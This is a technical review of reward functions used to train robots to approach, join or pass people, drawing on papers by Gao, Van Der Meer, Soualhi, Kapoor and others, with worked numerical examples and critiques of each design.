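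In R₅, discomfort means having to move. If forces with an average strength of 0.4 shift someone by half a metre, the robot loses 0.2 points before weighting. It would lose the same if forces half as strong moved them a full metre. The robot loses no points if someone dislikes it but stays where they are, like the people who stood rigid in front of Mitsunaga's robot.

The full reward is

R = wₑ · (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + w₄R₄) + wₐ · w₅R₅.

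Gao and colleagues call wₐ the altruism weight and wₑ the egoism weight, because wₑ multiplies every term related to the robot's own goal. They give no values for these or the other five weights. Neither named weight means much alone, since doubling wₐ has the same effect as doubling w₅. The seven weights amount to four independent ratios, and a designer needs all four to know how much the robot will disturb people in order to join them.

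### One path, two choices

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one path to the group and every weight except altruism is 1. On this path the robot earns 2 points for following the forces and 3 for arriving, loses 1 for the time it takes, and gets nothing from R₂. One person has to step back, so R₅ is −2. If the robot stays away until time runs out, it loses 3 points for time and nobody moves.

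| | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own terms | 4 | −3 |
| Displacement, before the altruism weight | −2 | 0 |
| Total with an altruism weight of 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Total with an altruism weight of 4 | −4 | −3 |

The robot joins at a weight of 1 and stays out at a weight of 4, with the switch at 3.5. Between 2 and 3.5, joining gives a negative total reward, but the robot still disturbs the conversation because leaving it alone would give an even lower total. The time penalty therefore affects how considerate the robot is as well as how efficient it is.

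A learning robot can also look for a gentler path. If that path lowered the robot's own score by 1.5 points but halved the displacement, the robot would still take the direct path at an altruism weight of 1. At a weight of 4, it would take the gentler path instead of staying out of the conversation.

Gao and colleagues trained the robot with Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. A robot that received everyone's exact position reached a total reward of −0.26. The best version that relied on a camera and its own speed reached −0.54, while random movement averaged −1.68. These totals combine all five reward terms, so they can't show whether the camera-guided robot displaced people more or just took longer.

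### Twenty viewers and twelve participants

The team compared the learned approach with one in which the three forces steered the robot directly. Twenty engineering students watched six videos of a simulated robot approaching a group, shown from above, and rated each approach from 1 to 7 for how polite, sociable, rude and human-like it was. Twelve other people, mostly computer science students, then met a real Pepper. Each stood facing an experimenter while the robot approached, then swapped places with the experimenter for a second approach. They repeated both steps with the other version of the robot.

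In both tests, people rated the learned approach as significantly more polite, less rude and more sociable, but not significantly more human-like. Dividing the average difference between the two versions by how much that difference varied from person to person makes the tests easier to compare. The published test statistics give these values:

| Advantage of the learned approach | 20 people watching videos | 12 people meeting the robot |
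|---|---|---|
| More polite | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| Less rude | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| More sociable | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| More human-like (not significant) | 0.23 | 0.21 |

It is encouraging that the tests agree, since an approach that looks fine on a screen could easily feel different at close range. *Point of View* (2026) argues that a bird's-eye view fails to capture what pedestrians experience, and uses virtual reality to compare the two perspectives on identical robot paths. But the advantage in politeness was only about half as large when people met the robot as when they watched it on a screen. With 12 participants and four questions, only the result for rudeness would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for asking several questions.

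Neither test can show that the discomfort penalty helped, because the robots also moved differently. The learned robot could adjust its speed to the situation, which Gao and colleagues expected to make it look more appropriate, while the forces controlled the other robot directly. Zhang and colleagues note that the original force model has no damping, so its characters can keep closing in and backing away. People might have found this movement rude whether or not they had to move themselves. A third robot, trained with an altruism weight of zero, would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of smoother movement. Gao and colleagues also didn't report how far people moved in either test, which the penalty was meant to reduce.

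### Making room can be a welcome

Gao and colleagues write that members of a group should change their positions to include a newcomer, but their reward function penalizes the robot when people move. The penalty is reasonable when the robot is choosing between two paths into the same willing group, because the path that makes people move less is probably more considerate. It can mislead as a measure of whether people want the robot there at all, since they may be moving to make room for it.

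*A dataset of human and robot approach behaviors* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021), by several of the same researchers, records how real groups react to a newcomer. Three people in motion-capture suits played a word game until a fourth player, or a remote-controlled Pepper robot, came over to join them. The team labelled the group's reaction "Accommodate" if members turned towards the newcomer, shifted their weight or stepped back to make space, and "Ignore" if the group carried on talking or stood still. The displacement penalty would lower the robot's reward when people stepped back to make space for it, but not when they ignored it.

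The recordings cover 380 approaches by people and 38 by the robot. Groups made room for the robot significantly less often than for a person, and participants also said they liked it less when the robot joined. The robot always came last, after up to 40 rounds with human newcomers, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is a problem for a simulator in which people respond to a robot by the same rules as to each other.

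Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour is much harder to simulate than physics. Their robot had the added problem that one model both moved the simulated people and scored the robot's effect on them. If real people step back later than the model predicts, or not at all, the robot has practised on the wrong reactions and received the wrong penalties. More training in the simulator would not reveal the error. The team planned to refine the policy with feedback from real people, such as how engaged they were.

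### Groups that want to be left alone

The simulated pair could not refuse the robot, because the forces in the simulation always moved them to make room for it, and it earned its bonus by reaching them. In the real test, the experimenter was there to be approached and the participants had agreed to take part. Both situations differ from approaching two strangers who are arguing in a station and may not want to be joined.

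People who don't want to interact with a robot may show very little. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes an earlier trial of a robotic rubbish bin in a campus café, where people showed they didn't want to interact by pointedly giving no social signals. A pair who stood still and kept looking at each other would produce no displacement penalty. For the 2025 paper, Bu and colleagues analysed 274 encounters with two remote-controlled bins in a New York plaza, and found that people were also reacting to the idea of using robots as bins and to what it might mean for society. If people object to the idea itself, a robot wouldn't remove that objection by taking a gentler path.

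A group of people usually lets a newcomer in by offering them a part in the conversation, according to research that Tanjim and colleagues cite in their review. They recommend that a robot look for signs that the group is open to it, signal that it is available and wait for the group to agree before it addresses anyone. Gao's reward function would discourage this, since the robot loses points for every moment it waits and gains none for finding out that the group doesn't want it to join.

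### Newer robots that join groups

Zhang and colleagues reversed the roles, so that a group of simulated robots made room for a newcomer. Their controller plans ahead using an extended version of the forces, without being trained on a reward function. A safety filter then changes any command that would bring a robot too close to something. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for collisions, because the controller can't trade them for faster progress. The filter still can't guarantee safety, since the newcomer may move unpredictably.

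In rooms, corridors and lifts, a robot using the original force model was touching something in 57% of video frames, compared with 0.18% for the new controller. But the original model violated personal space less often, in 22% of frames against 33%. A designer who measured comfort only by personal space would therefore have chosen the original model, even though its robots kept hitting the walls. Forty online viewers compared the new controller with a simpler version of the extended model. They significantly preferred the new controller on at least some questions in three of eight scenes, and had no significant preference in the other five.

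In *Where Should I Join?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict where a newcomer should stand. When a user gives an instruction such as "Join the queue at the coffee stall", the software finds the right people, then chooses a free position and a direction to face. The team used 10,000 simulated scenes of conversations, queues and audiences to train the part that chooses the position. This variety matters because a queue has no shared space in the middle, so a robot that moved to its centre would be pushing in.

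A four-legged robot using this method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials involving seated conversations, standing conversations and queues. In conversations, success meant stopping between 0.5 and 1.2 m from a member and facing within 30 degrees of the group's midpoint. Fifteen people also marked on photographs where they would join each group, and the robot's predictions matched their choices better than those of the general-purpose AI models the team tested. The study did not ask the people in the photographs whether they wanted a robot to join them.

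## Distance penalties borrowed from crowd navigation

Gao's robot lost points when people had to move out of its way. Robots that only need to get past people usually have a simpler penalty, which subtracts points for coming closer than a set distance. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, still used this penalty. Three earlier navigation systems, the oldest from 2017, had the same core reward function. At each time step the robot receives:

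- 1 point for reaching its goal
- −0.5 for colliding with a person
- −0.05 for colliding with an obstacle
- −(0.2 − gap) × Δt / 2 if the gap to the nearest person is less than 0.2 m
- 0 otherwise.

The gap is the distance from the edge of the robot to the edge of the person, and Δt is the time step, 0.25 seconds. Two smaller terms reward progress towards the goal and penalise sharp turns.

### What an intrusion costs

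At a gap of 0.1 m, the penalty for each step is (0.2 − 0.1) × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0125 points, or 0.05 points per second. Ignoring discounting, 20 seconds at that distance would cancel the reward for reaching the goal. The robot's successful trips took about 18 seconds on average, so it could spend an entire trip of that length 10 cm from somebody and still finish with a slightly positive total.

The penalty can still change the robot's route, because the robot is choosing between ways of reaching the goal and a detour also loses little reward. The core reward function has no time penalty, so arriving late only reduces the goal reward through discounting. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step later after 18 seconds loses about 0.005 points, while a step at a gap of 0.1 m halfway through the trip loses about 0.009. The robot should therefore accept a delay of nearly two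 steps to avoid one step of intrusion.

The penalty depends only on the nearest person, so the robot gets no larger a penalty for squeezing between two people than for brushing past one of them. It also applies only within 0.2 m, less than half the depth of Hall's intimate zone. Van Der Meer and colleagues scored comfort by a stricter standard, the share of a trip that the robot spent more than 0.5 m from everyone, so time spent between 0.2 and 0.5 m from someone lowered the robot's comfort score but not its reward. In their first set of simulated tests, the version with the best social behaviour scored 90%. The team also tested on two real robots, but still measured comfort by distance rather than by ratings from the people nearby.

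### Passing someone and stopping to talk

A distance penalty suits a robot that passes people because the robot has no reason to be near them. More space never makes them less comfortable, and the encounter is over in a second or two. But a greeting robot has to come close and stay there.

If a designer copies the penalty unchanged, the robot can stop 21 cm from a stranger's face and start talking without a penalty. Raising the discomfort distance to something more conversational, such as 1.2 m, would discourage this, but a robot that talks to someone from 1 m away would then lose 0.1 points per second. In a one-minute conversation it would lose 6 points, six times the reward for reaching the goal, even if the person was enjoying the conversation. The robot could learn to end conversations early or avoid starting them.

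The formula also applies the same penalty whether the robot or the person moved closer. With a discomfort distance of 1.2 m, it would have penalized the receptionist robot studied by Moujahid and colleagues whenever a visitor chose to come nearer than that, even though the robot couldn't move.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, used a reward that fits conversation better. Their humanoid receives the most points for being 1.2 m from a person and fewer if it is either closer or further away:

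1.5 × exp(−α × (distance − 1.2)²).

The paper doesn't give a value for α, which sets how quickly the reward fades. With α = 1, the robot would receive 1.5 points per step at 1.2 m, 0.92 at 0.5 m, 0.55 at 2.2 m and almost nothing at 3.2 m. This reward gives the robot a reason to approach people but stop before it crowds them.

The drawback is that the robot receives these points at every step while somebody is nearby, whether or not that person wants company. A robot could therefore score highly by following a shopper around at 1.2 m. Wang's humanoid also receives up to 2 points per step for walking at the speed and in the direction it is given, which limits this incentive. A greeting robot that chooses its own movements would need some other limit, such as a penalty for following a person who walks away.

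Wang and colleagues also added two terms to discourage fast approaches, one for the robot's speed towards the nearest object or person and one for its acceleration. As printed, each term has a minus sign in its formula and another in its weight. The two cancel, so the robot would gain points for rushing at people. The text describes both terms as penalties, so one minus sign in each is probably a mistake.

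Even with the sign corrected, the speed term alone wouldn't discourage a fast approach. Suppose the robot closes in by 2 m and takes ten steps per second. At 0.5 m/s it loses 0.5 points on each of 40 steps, and at 1 m/s it loses 1 point on each of 20 steps. The total is 20 points either way, so a designer who copied only the speed term would penalise the approach itself rather than its speed. The acceleration term penalises the faster approach more, because the robot loses 10 points getting up to 1 m/s and 5 getting up to 0.5 m/s.

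The team tested comfort on a course of static obstacles. The robot with the comfort terms spent 2.2 seconds between 0.6 and 1.2 m from an obstacle, compared with 3.1 seconds for the robot without them. This suggests the robot with the comfort terms keeps farther from obstacles, although the two robots may also have differed in their safety rule. But static obstacles can't feel discomfort, and the term that peaks at 1.2 m applies only to people.

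### Charging more for speed

The reward function in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* combines distance and speed in one penalty. For each person nearer than 0.5 m, the robot loses

0.15 × (1 − distance / 0.5) × (1 + speed / maximum speed)

points per step. An intrusion at full speed therefore costs twice as much per step as one at a standstill. (The printed formula and the text name different reference speeds. This is the version in the text.)

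But a fast robot is also gone sooner. Suppose its maximum speed is 1 m/s and its path takes it through 0.6 m of someone's space, at half the full depth on average. With the paper's time step of 0.15 seconds, the totals are:

| | At 0.5 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent too close | 8 | 4 |
| Total penalty without the speed factor | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Total penalty with the speed factor | 0.90 | 0.60 |

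A robot still incurs a smaller penalty by rushing past than by going slowly, although the speed factor narrows the difference. A penalty proportional to the square of the speed would reverse this. Whether that would be more considerate depends on whether people prefer a short, fast intrusion to a long, slow one, which can't be determined from the formula.

The 0.5 m also leaves less space than it seems to, because it is measured to the centre of the person's body. The simulated pedestrians have a radius of 0.4 m and the robot 0.2 m, so if the distance starts from the robot's centre, their outlines already overlap when the penalty begins. The simulator only counts contact with a shoe as a collision, so this overlap doesn't count as one.

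The same reward function gives the robot points for stopping when somebody is within 1.5 m in front of it, and more points the nearer they are. With a person 0.75 m ahead, a stationary robot gains 0.05 points per step and loses 0.02 for the time, a net gain of 0.03. It gets those points whether it is making way for someone or blocking their path. The trained robot ran out of time in only 0.7% of tests, so it didn't learn to wait for points. But a conventional planner had the highest score for yielding, 64.5%, partly because it tended to freeze near people, and it ran out of time in 20% of tests.

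In the paper, the robot loses 50 points for walking into a person who is visible ahead, but only 3.5 when someone approaches from the side and touches it or bumps into it while it is stationary. This distinction would help a greeting robot. The penalty for getting too close doesn't include it, but a designer could add it so that the robot doesn't lose points when a person steps up to it.

### Smooth fields around people

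With a threshold, the robot's reward changes only after it has come too close. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, replaced the threshold with a field around each person that fades with distance. They built the field from four overlapping bell curves, one for each of Hall's zones, the highest for the intimate zone. With their published settings, its strength is about 0.62 at the person's position, 0.42 at 0.45 m, 0.17 at 1.2 m and 0.05 at 2.6 m.

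The program adds up the fields of everyone in view and takes a weighted average over the area within 5 m of the robot. The reward function then subtracts 15 times any increase in this average since the last step and adds 15 times any decrease. The robot therefore receives no further penalty for staying close to someone once it has arrived.

A one-time penalty for approaching would work well for a welcome conversation, because the robot could then talk for as long as the person likes without further penalty. If the person wanted to be left alone, it would work badly, since the penalty would be the same whether the robot stayed for a second or an hour.

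It also means a robot that pushes through a crowd regains the points it lost once it comes out the other side. Without discounting, its total depends only on how crowded its surroundings were at the start and end. Discounting leaves a small net loss, because at the team's discount factor of 0.99, points regained ten steps later are worth about 90% of the points lost.

Even so, the field changed what the simulated robot did. Soualhi and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network with four reward functions and tested them in two scenarios. In all four combinations of network and scenario, the robot with the field kept the largest average minimum distance from people. For one network, in a scenario where people crossed a circle, the share of time spent within 0.45 m of someone was:

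- 11.1% with no comfort term
- 8.8% with a penalty for distance
- 7.3% with a penalty for closing in quickly
- 6.6% with the field.

One possible reason is that the robot received a signal long before it was in anyone's personal space, and training rarely finds the policy with the highest possible total anyway. The weighting is also so broad that a spot 3 m from the robot counts two-thirds as much as the spot where it stands, so the robot may have learned to avoid crowded areas rather than to judge its distance from a particular person.

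All the people were simulated, and the comfort figures cover only trips on which the robot reached its goal. In a corridor, the same network with the field failed on about a quarter of its trips, mostly by hitting someone, and those collisions didn't count against its comfort score.

### More room for unpredictable or unhappy people

A single discomfort distance is hard to choose even in a simulator. In *Stranger Danger!*, a robot with a discomfort distance of 0 m often hit people, while robots with distances above 0.1 m were so cautious that they often ran out of time. Yet Van Der Meer's robot, with a discomfort distance of 0.2 m, reached its goal in 94% of trips. The right distance evidently depends on the crowd and on the rest of the reward function.

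*Stranger Danger!* instead varied the distance from person to person. The simulated pedestrians mixed collision-avoiding movement with random movement, and a number ρ set how much was random. The discomfort distance was 0.2 m + ρ, ranging from 0.2 m for a fully predictable person to 0.7 m for the most erratic ones in training. In use, a small neural network estimated ρ from how the person had been moving.

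Across 100 difficult scenarios, collisions fell from 153 with the original robot to 28, and the share of time spent in somebody's personal space fell from 17% to 11%. The variable distance accounts for only part of the improvement, because practising with erratic pedestrians alone reduced collisions to 39. When the team then gave the robot the estimates of ρ without changing its reward function, collisions rose to 84. They fell to 28 only when the discomfort distance also depended on ρ.

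This rule could be the opposite of what a greeting robot needs. The pedestrians in training never stopped moving, so the trained robot treated real people who stood still or stopped as unpredictable and gave them more room. In a lobby, someone who stops and hesitates may be the person most likely to want help.

*EmoBipedNav*, the two-legged robot that responds to emotions, uses discomfort distances of 0.2 m for a happy person, 0.35 m for a neutral one and 0.5 m for one who looks angry, sad, fearful or surprised. These numbers are based on psychology research into how far people stay from someone with an angry or sad face, which may differ from how much room an angry or sad person wants.

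The robot loses a flat 0.1 points for each walking step inside anyone's discomfort distance, no matter how far inside it is. Reaching the goal earns 0.5 points, so five such steps, which take two seconds, cancel that reward. The larger penalty of 0.6 per step, which reduced intrusions but lengthened trips, equals the penalty for a collision and exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. The paper gives no figures for its test of this larger penalty.

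The paper does give figures for the distances. They show how many walking steps the robot took inside people's discomfort distances over 500 simulated trips, always judged by the three emotion-dependent distances:

| Discomfort distance in training | Near happy people | Near neutral people | Near unhappy people | Trips that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m for everyone | 50 | 181 | 1,352 | 95.0% |
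| 0.5 m for everyone | 81 | 138 | 1,167 | 93.8% |
| Depends on emotion | 56 | 166 | 1,198 | 94.0% |

Adjusting the robot's distance to people's emotions reduced intrusions on unhappy people by 11%, but giving everyone 0.5 m reduced them by 14% without reading faces. The emotion-dependent version did better near happy people and static obstacles. This benefit is modest for a system that depends on software correctly recognising strangers' expressions. In these tests, the robot knew every emotion in advance.

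### How comfortable people are when a robot passes

None of these tests involved asking people how close was too close, but Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) did ask in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*. They had 41 people stand still in a laboratory while a robot drove past in front of them, behind them or to one side. For 20 people the robot was a Pepper, and for the other 21 it was a boxy vehicle of the kind that moves goods in warehouses. The robot passed each person 24 times at a slow 0.35 m/s, and they rated their comfort from 1 to 7 after each pass.

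Comfort rose with distance, as expected, but also depended on direction. Comfort ratings for Pepper averaged 5.47 when it passed in front of participants and 4.19 when it passed behind them, with the two sides in between. For the vehicle, the averages were 5.36 in front and 4.87 behind. Some participants explained that they could hear the robot behind them, or feel the floor vibrate, but couldn't see where it was going.

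Neggers and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings for each direction. They measured distance from the robot's centre to the person's centre, whereas the standard penalty uses the gap between their edges. The table converts one to the other using an assumed body radius of about 13 cm, which fits the participants' average waist size.

| | Comfort at a gap of 0.2 m | Comfort at a gap of 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
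| Pepper passing in front | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Pepper passing behind | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Vehicle passing in front | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Vehicle passing behind | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The standard penalty is zero in both columns, although comfort was about 1 to 1.7 points higher at the larger gap. People were about as uncomfortable when Pepper passed half a metre behind them as when it passed 20 cm in front. The standard penalty treats both sides the same, so a robot trained with it may well go behind a person to save time.

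The results probably exaggerate how much people mind a robot behind them, since the participants were waiting for it and had been told to judge it. Someone absorbed in a phone might not notice a robot passing behind, and might be startled when one appeared in front. The team compared its study with earlier corridor studies, in which people gave somewhat higher ratings at similar distances, perhaps because they were walking and could move away. The curves are also averages, and distance predicted individual ratings poorly in the corridor test by Jafari and colleagues.

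Soualhi and colleagues added direction to their reward function by testing fields that changed shape with the direction a person was walking. Compared with the round field, the share of time within 0.45 m of someone rose from 6.6% to 11.7% for one network and from 9.2% to 13.8% for the other. Neither network learned to favour front or back, and intrusions stayed almost evenly split between the two. The team suggests that directional fields are harder to learn from because they change abruptly when people turn. Satake's mall robot avoided this problem because its designers wrote the preference for frontal approaches into its planner.

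The different penalties also have different effects once a robot has stopped to talk:

| Reward function | Where the comfort term begins | If the robot stays close |
|---|---|---|
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | Gap of 0.2 m | Keeps losing points |
| *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* | 0.5 m from the person's centre | Keeps losing points, but fewer when stationary |
| *Stranger Danger!* | 0.2 m, plus up to 0.5 m in training for erratic movement | Keeps losing points |
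| *EmoBipedNav* | 0.2, 0.35 or 0.5 m, depending on emotion | Keeps losing points at a flat rate |
| Soualhi and colleagues | No fixed edge | Loses nothing more |
| Wang and colleagues | No fixed edge, best at 1.2 m | Keeps gaining points |

### A different distance for each activity

How close a robot can come without disturbing someone may also depend on what the person is doing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Approaching Behavior* (Raggioli, D'Asaro and Rossi, 2023) describes a robot designed to check on older people with dementia at home. It has to come close enough to recognise what the person is doing, preferably without being noticed. A greeting robot is meant to be noticed, but it also has to approach people without bothering them.

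The robot has a stopping range for each of six activities:

| Activity | Posture | Stopping range |
|---|---|---|
| Working on a computer | Sitting | 0.3–1.5 m |
| Watching television | Sitting | 0.6–1.8 m |
| Talking to someone on the couch | Sitting | 0.9–2.1 m |
| Talking on the phone | Standing | 1.2–2.4 m |
| Making coffee | Standing | 1.5–2.7 m |
| Ironing | Standing | 1.8–3.0 m |

The robot gives more room to people who are standing. It also gives more room to people whose activity takes less concentration, because the team's earlier work found that a nearby robot distracted those people more.

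Raggioli and colleagues trained two policies, each with its own reward function. One steers the robot towards the person. It receives 10 points if the robot ends up within the stopping range and −10 if it fails, for instance by coming too close or approaching from behind. On the way there, it receives 0 for any step that doesn't increase the distance. If the distance does increase, it receives

−A − D,

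where A is how confident the software is about the person's activity, from 0 to 1, and D is the previous distance minus the current one.

As printed, this formula penalizes a large retreat less than a small one. When the robot moves away, D is negative, so subtracting it adds points. With A at 0.8, the robot loses 0.7 points for retreating 0.1 m but only 0.4 points for retreating 0.4 m. The paper gives the range of D as 0 to 1, which would fit a retreat if the two distances were swapped. The penalties would then be 0.9 and 1.2 points, so this is probably a misprint rather than a fault in the robot.

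This reward function has no term for the person's reaction. The designers put all their knowledge of comfort into the stopping ranges, and the robot learns to reach them.

The other policy takes over within the stopping range and chooses one last step of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 m towards the person. Its reward is

−(1 − A × disengagement).

Disengagement runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the person takes no notice of the robot. With A at 0.9, the robot loses 0.28 points if disengagement is 0.8 and 0.64 if it is 0.4. Moving closer raises A by making the camera's reading of the activity more reliable, but it may also attract the person's attention. The formula has no penalty for leaving the stopping range, so the last step can undo what the other policy achieved.

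Raggioli and colleagues compared the learned last step with simple rules over 9,000 simulated episodes:

| Last step | Average final distance | Average disengagement | Episodes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay put | 1.79 m | 0.52 | 84.2% |
| Always 0.3 m | 1.60 m | 0.47 | 79.7% |
| Always 0.6 m | 1.48 m | 0.40 | 71.0% |
| Always 0.9 m | 1.45 m | 0.34 | 58.0% |
| Chosen at random | 1.58 m | 0.44 | 72.8% |
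| Learned policy | 1.54 m | 0.45 | 77.4% |

Staying put disturbed people least and succeeded most often. The learned policy was barely better than random choice on disengagement, although it stayed within the rules more often. The team calls the learned policy a favourable compromise because it brought the robot 25 cm closer than staying put did.

That compromise looks poor even by the robot's reward function. The simulation reduces the camera's confidence by 10% for every metre of distance, so moving from 1.79 to 1.54 m raises A by only about 0.025. If the software always recognised the activity, multiplying the averages would give a reward of about −0.57 for staying put and −0.62 for the learned policy. This rough estimate suggests that staying put, the simplest policy available, was better than the one the robot learned.

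This may be because of how the people were simulated. The team had filmed 20 people aged 53 to 82 with a Pepper standing about 1.5 or 2.5 m away, and used software to estimate from the videos how disengaged they were. For each activity, the simulator drew a random disengagement value from the range recorded at 1.5 m if the robot was near and from the range recorded at 2.5 m if it was far.

For people working on a computer, ironing or talking on the couch, the midpoints of the two ranges are almost identical, so on average moving closer made almost no difference to how much they noticed the robot. For people watching television, the midpoint is higher when the robot is near (0.61) than when it is far (0.48), so moving closer would disturb them less. Only the phone and coffee ranges clearly favor keeping the robot farther away.

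The recordings also don't cover the distances at which the robot operates. The robot may come as close as 0.3 m to someone at a computer, but the simulator assigns that person reactions recorded from people who had a robot 1.5 m away. The policy therefore could not have learned how people feel about a robot at 0.3 m.

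## Rewards learned from people's ratings and examples

Raggioli's team decided how much room to give a person making coffee, and the designers of the other distance penalties also decided in advance what bothers people. A designer can instead show people examples of a robot's behaviour, collect their ratings and train a neural network to predict how they would rate a new situation. The robot then loses points when the predicted rating is poor. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) built this option into *SocNavGym*, a free simulator for robots that move among people, and compared it with a hand-written penalty.

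They argue that the usual reward functions suit collision avoidance better than social behaviour. A distance penalty starts at an arbitrary threshold and ignores speed, the direction people are facing and whether they are interacting. A robot can disturb two people by driving between them while they talk, without entering either person's personal space.

The simulator's hand-written option gives 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and a small reward for progress, with the familiar distance penalty inside 0.6 m. The learned option replaces the distance penalty with

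δ × (score − 1),

where the network's score runs from 0 (extreme disturbance) to 1 (none) and δ is a weight. At a score of 0.8, the robot loses 0.2δ points.

The two options also differ in ways unrelated to ratings. The hand-written penalty replaces the robot's reward for progress when the robot is inside the discomfort distance, while the learned penalty is added to that reward. The learned penalty also applies at every step and at any distance, so unless the score is 1, the total penalty grows with the time the robot takes as well as with how much it disturbs people.

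### Where the ratings came from

*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues, 2021) describes the network and its training data. Six people watched four-second simulated clips of a robot in a room and judged the last second of each. They scored two statements from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect): that the robot caused no disturbance, and that it moved efficiently towards its goal without causing any. The team expanded the resulting 13,406 scored clips to about 53,600 by mirroring the scenes and reversing the robot's direction, which assumes that a robot driving backwards bothers people no more than one driving forwards.

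The raters could give their own opinions, but they also received guidelines, including that a robot may be more disturbing the closer it gets and that shorter distances are acceptable in small, crowded rooms. Bachiller and colleagues later report that the trained network lets the robot come closer to people in a crowded room. This shows that the network learned the pattern, but it is weak evidence that people feel this way, because the team had suggested it to the raters.

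An earlier set of ratings, *SocNav1* (Manso, Núñez and colleagues, 2019), had stricter rules. Twelve people rated still drawings of rooms seen from above. Raters were instructed to give 0 if the robot hit a person, no more than 20 if it entered the space between two people who were interacting, and lower scores the more people it interrupted. Three of the 12 were researchers on the project and the rest were computer science students, all living in Spain. A designer who trains a network on such ratings still relies on hand-written rules, but indirectly, because the raters were told to apply them.

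Manso and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings describe how people think they would feel, and that being there might feel different. They reply that measuring real reactions would be very difficult and expensive, and that real scenes could not safely include collisions. The safety argument is good for collisions but weaker for greetings, since a researcher can let a robot greet a stranger and then ask the stranger about it.

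### What the network takes in

The network receives each scene as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Every person, object and wall segment is a point, and so are the goal and the room. Links join people to the people or objects they are interacting with, and join everything to the room. Each person's point records their position, distance, speed and orientation relative to the robot, and the room's point records the number of people and the robot's speed. The network takes three graphs, one second apart.

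In each layer of the network, every point updates its values using those of its neighbours. After several layers, the room's point contains information from the whole scene, and the network calculates both scores from it. A conversation between two people can therefore affect the scores even when the robot is not near either of them.

The graph leaves out faces, voices and what the robot says. The score changes if a person steps back, because their position changes, but not if they stiffen or frown like the people Mitsunaga's robot misread.

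On clips outside its training data, the network's typical error (the square root of the published mean squared error) was about 19 points out of 100, roughly the gap between "acceptable" and "good". Individual raters differed from the group's average by about as much, so Bachiller and colleagues call the result close to human accuracy.

An error of that size matters more in a reward function than in a test. In a test, scores that are too high partly cancel out scores that are too low. But a learning robot favours situations with high scores, so it tends to end up in those the network scores too highly. Raters may never have seen some of these situations, because the robot in the clips was driven by a supervised program or a person with a joystick, and neither was set up to look for the network's mistakes.

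### The comparison in three rooms

Kapoor and colleagues trained a robot with each reward function for 50,000 episodes in each of three simulated rooms. The first room had one walking person and a plant. The other two each had seven people, including a standing group and a walking group, and a table with a laptop that one person could stop to use. In the third room, the walking group could form and break up during an episode.

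The table gives results from 100 test trips per robot. The share of trips completed and the points lost per step are calculated from the published figures.

| | Room 1, hand-written | Room 1, learned | Room 2, hand-written | Room 2, learned | Room 3, hand-written | Room 3, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed | 81% | 68% | 48% | 80% | 34% | 95% |
| Trips that ran out of time | 10% | 26% | 50% | 8% | 53% | 4% |
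| Trips that hit a person | 2% | 2% | 0% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Time within 0.45 m of someone | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Points lost for disturbance, by the network's score | 5.5 | 2.4 | 17.8 | 4.6 | 22.4 | 5.4 |
| The same, per step | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned reward produced better social behaviour in all three rooms and much better navigation in the two busy ones. The same network supplied the reward in training and scored the test, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence, the drop in points lost for disturbing people. Those points are also added up over time, so a slower robot loses more. In the third room the total loss fell by 76%, but the loss per step fell by only about 41%.

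Results were mixed on measures that don't depend on the network. In both busy rooms, the robot with the learned reward kept a larger average distance from the nearest person than the other robot did, but it also spent more of its time within 0.45 m of someone. In the second room, it hit people on six trips, while the other robot hit nobody.

The improvement in navigation may have come from a penalty on waiting rather than from social understanding. In the third room, the robot with the hand-written reward stood still for about half of its time. As long as it stayed more than 0.6 m from everyone, waiting only delayed its goal reward, while the other robot received the learned penalty at every step with an imperfect score. Adding SocNavGym's optional penalty for each time step to the hand-written reward would have shown how much of the difference came from the ratings.

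Too large a weight on the learned score, δ, could also undo the benefit. Kapoor and colleagues don't give δ. If it were 1 and the robot lost 0.06 points per step, its average in the second room, a trip with 40 steps left would score 1 − 40 × 0.06 = −1.4, ignoring discounting and the reward for progress. Crashing immediately would score −1 if a collision ends the episode, so the robot would do better to crash. With δ at 0.1, the same trip would score 0.76. The robot completed 80% of its trips in that room, so the actual weights evidently discouraged crashing, but a designer who copied the network without those weights could get a robot that learns to crash.

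The team did not ask anyone to rate the trained robots. Showing new raters a few hundred clips of both robots, without telling them which was which, would have tested the main claim directly. Hand-written distance rewards have remained in use, and Soualhi and colleagues proposed one three years after SocNavGym.

### Rating a whole trip and its purpose

Kapoor's network rates a few seconds at a time, without information about why the robot is there. Several of the same researchers addressed both problems in a newer network, SN26. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) showed people overhead videos of complete trips, each with a sentence about the robot's job. One robot was carrying samples of a deadly virus, and another was looking for a fire extinguisher because it had detected a fire.

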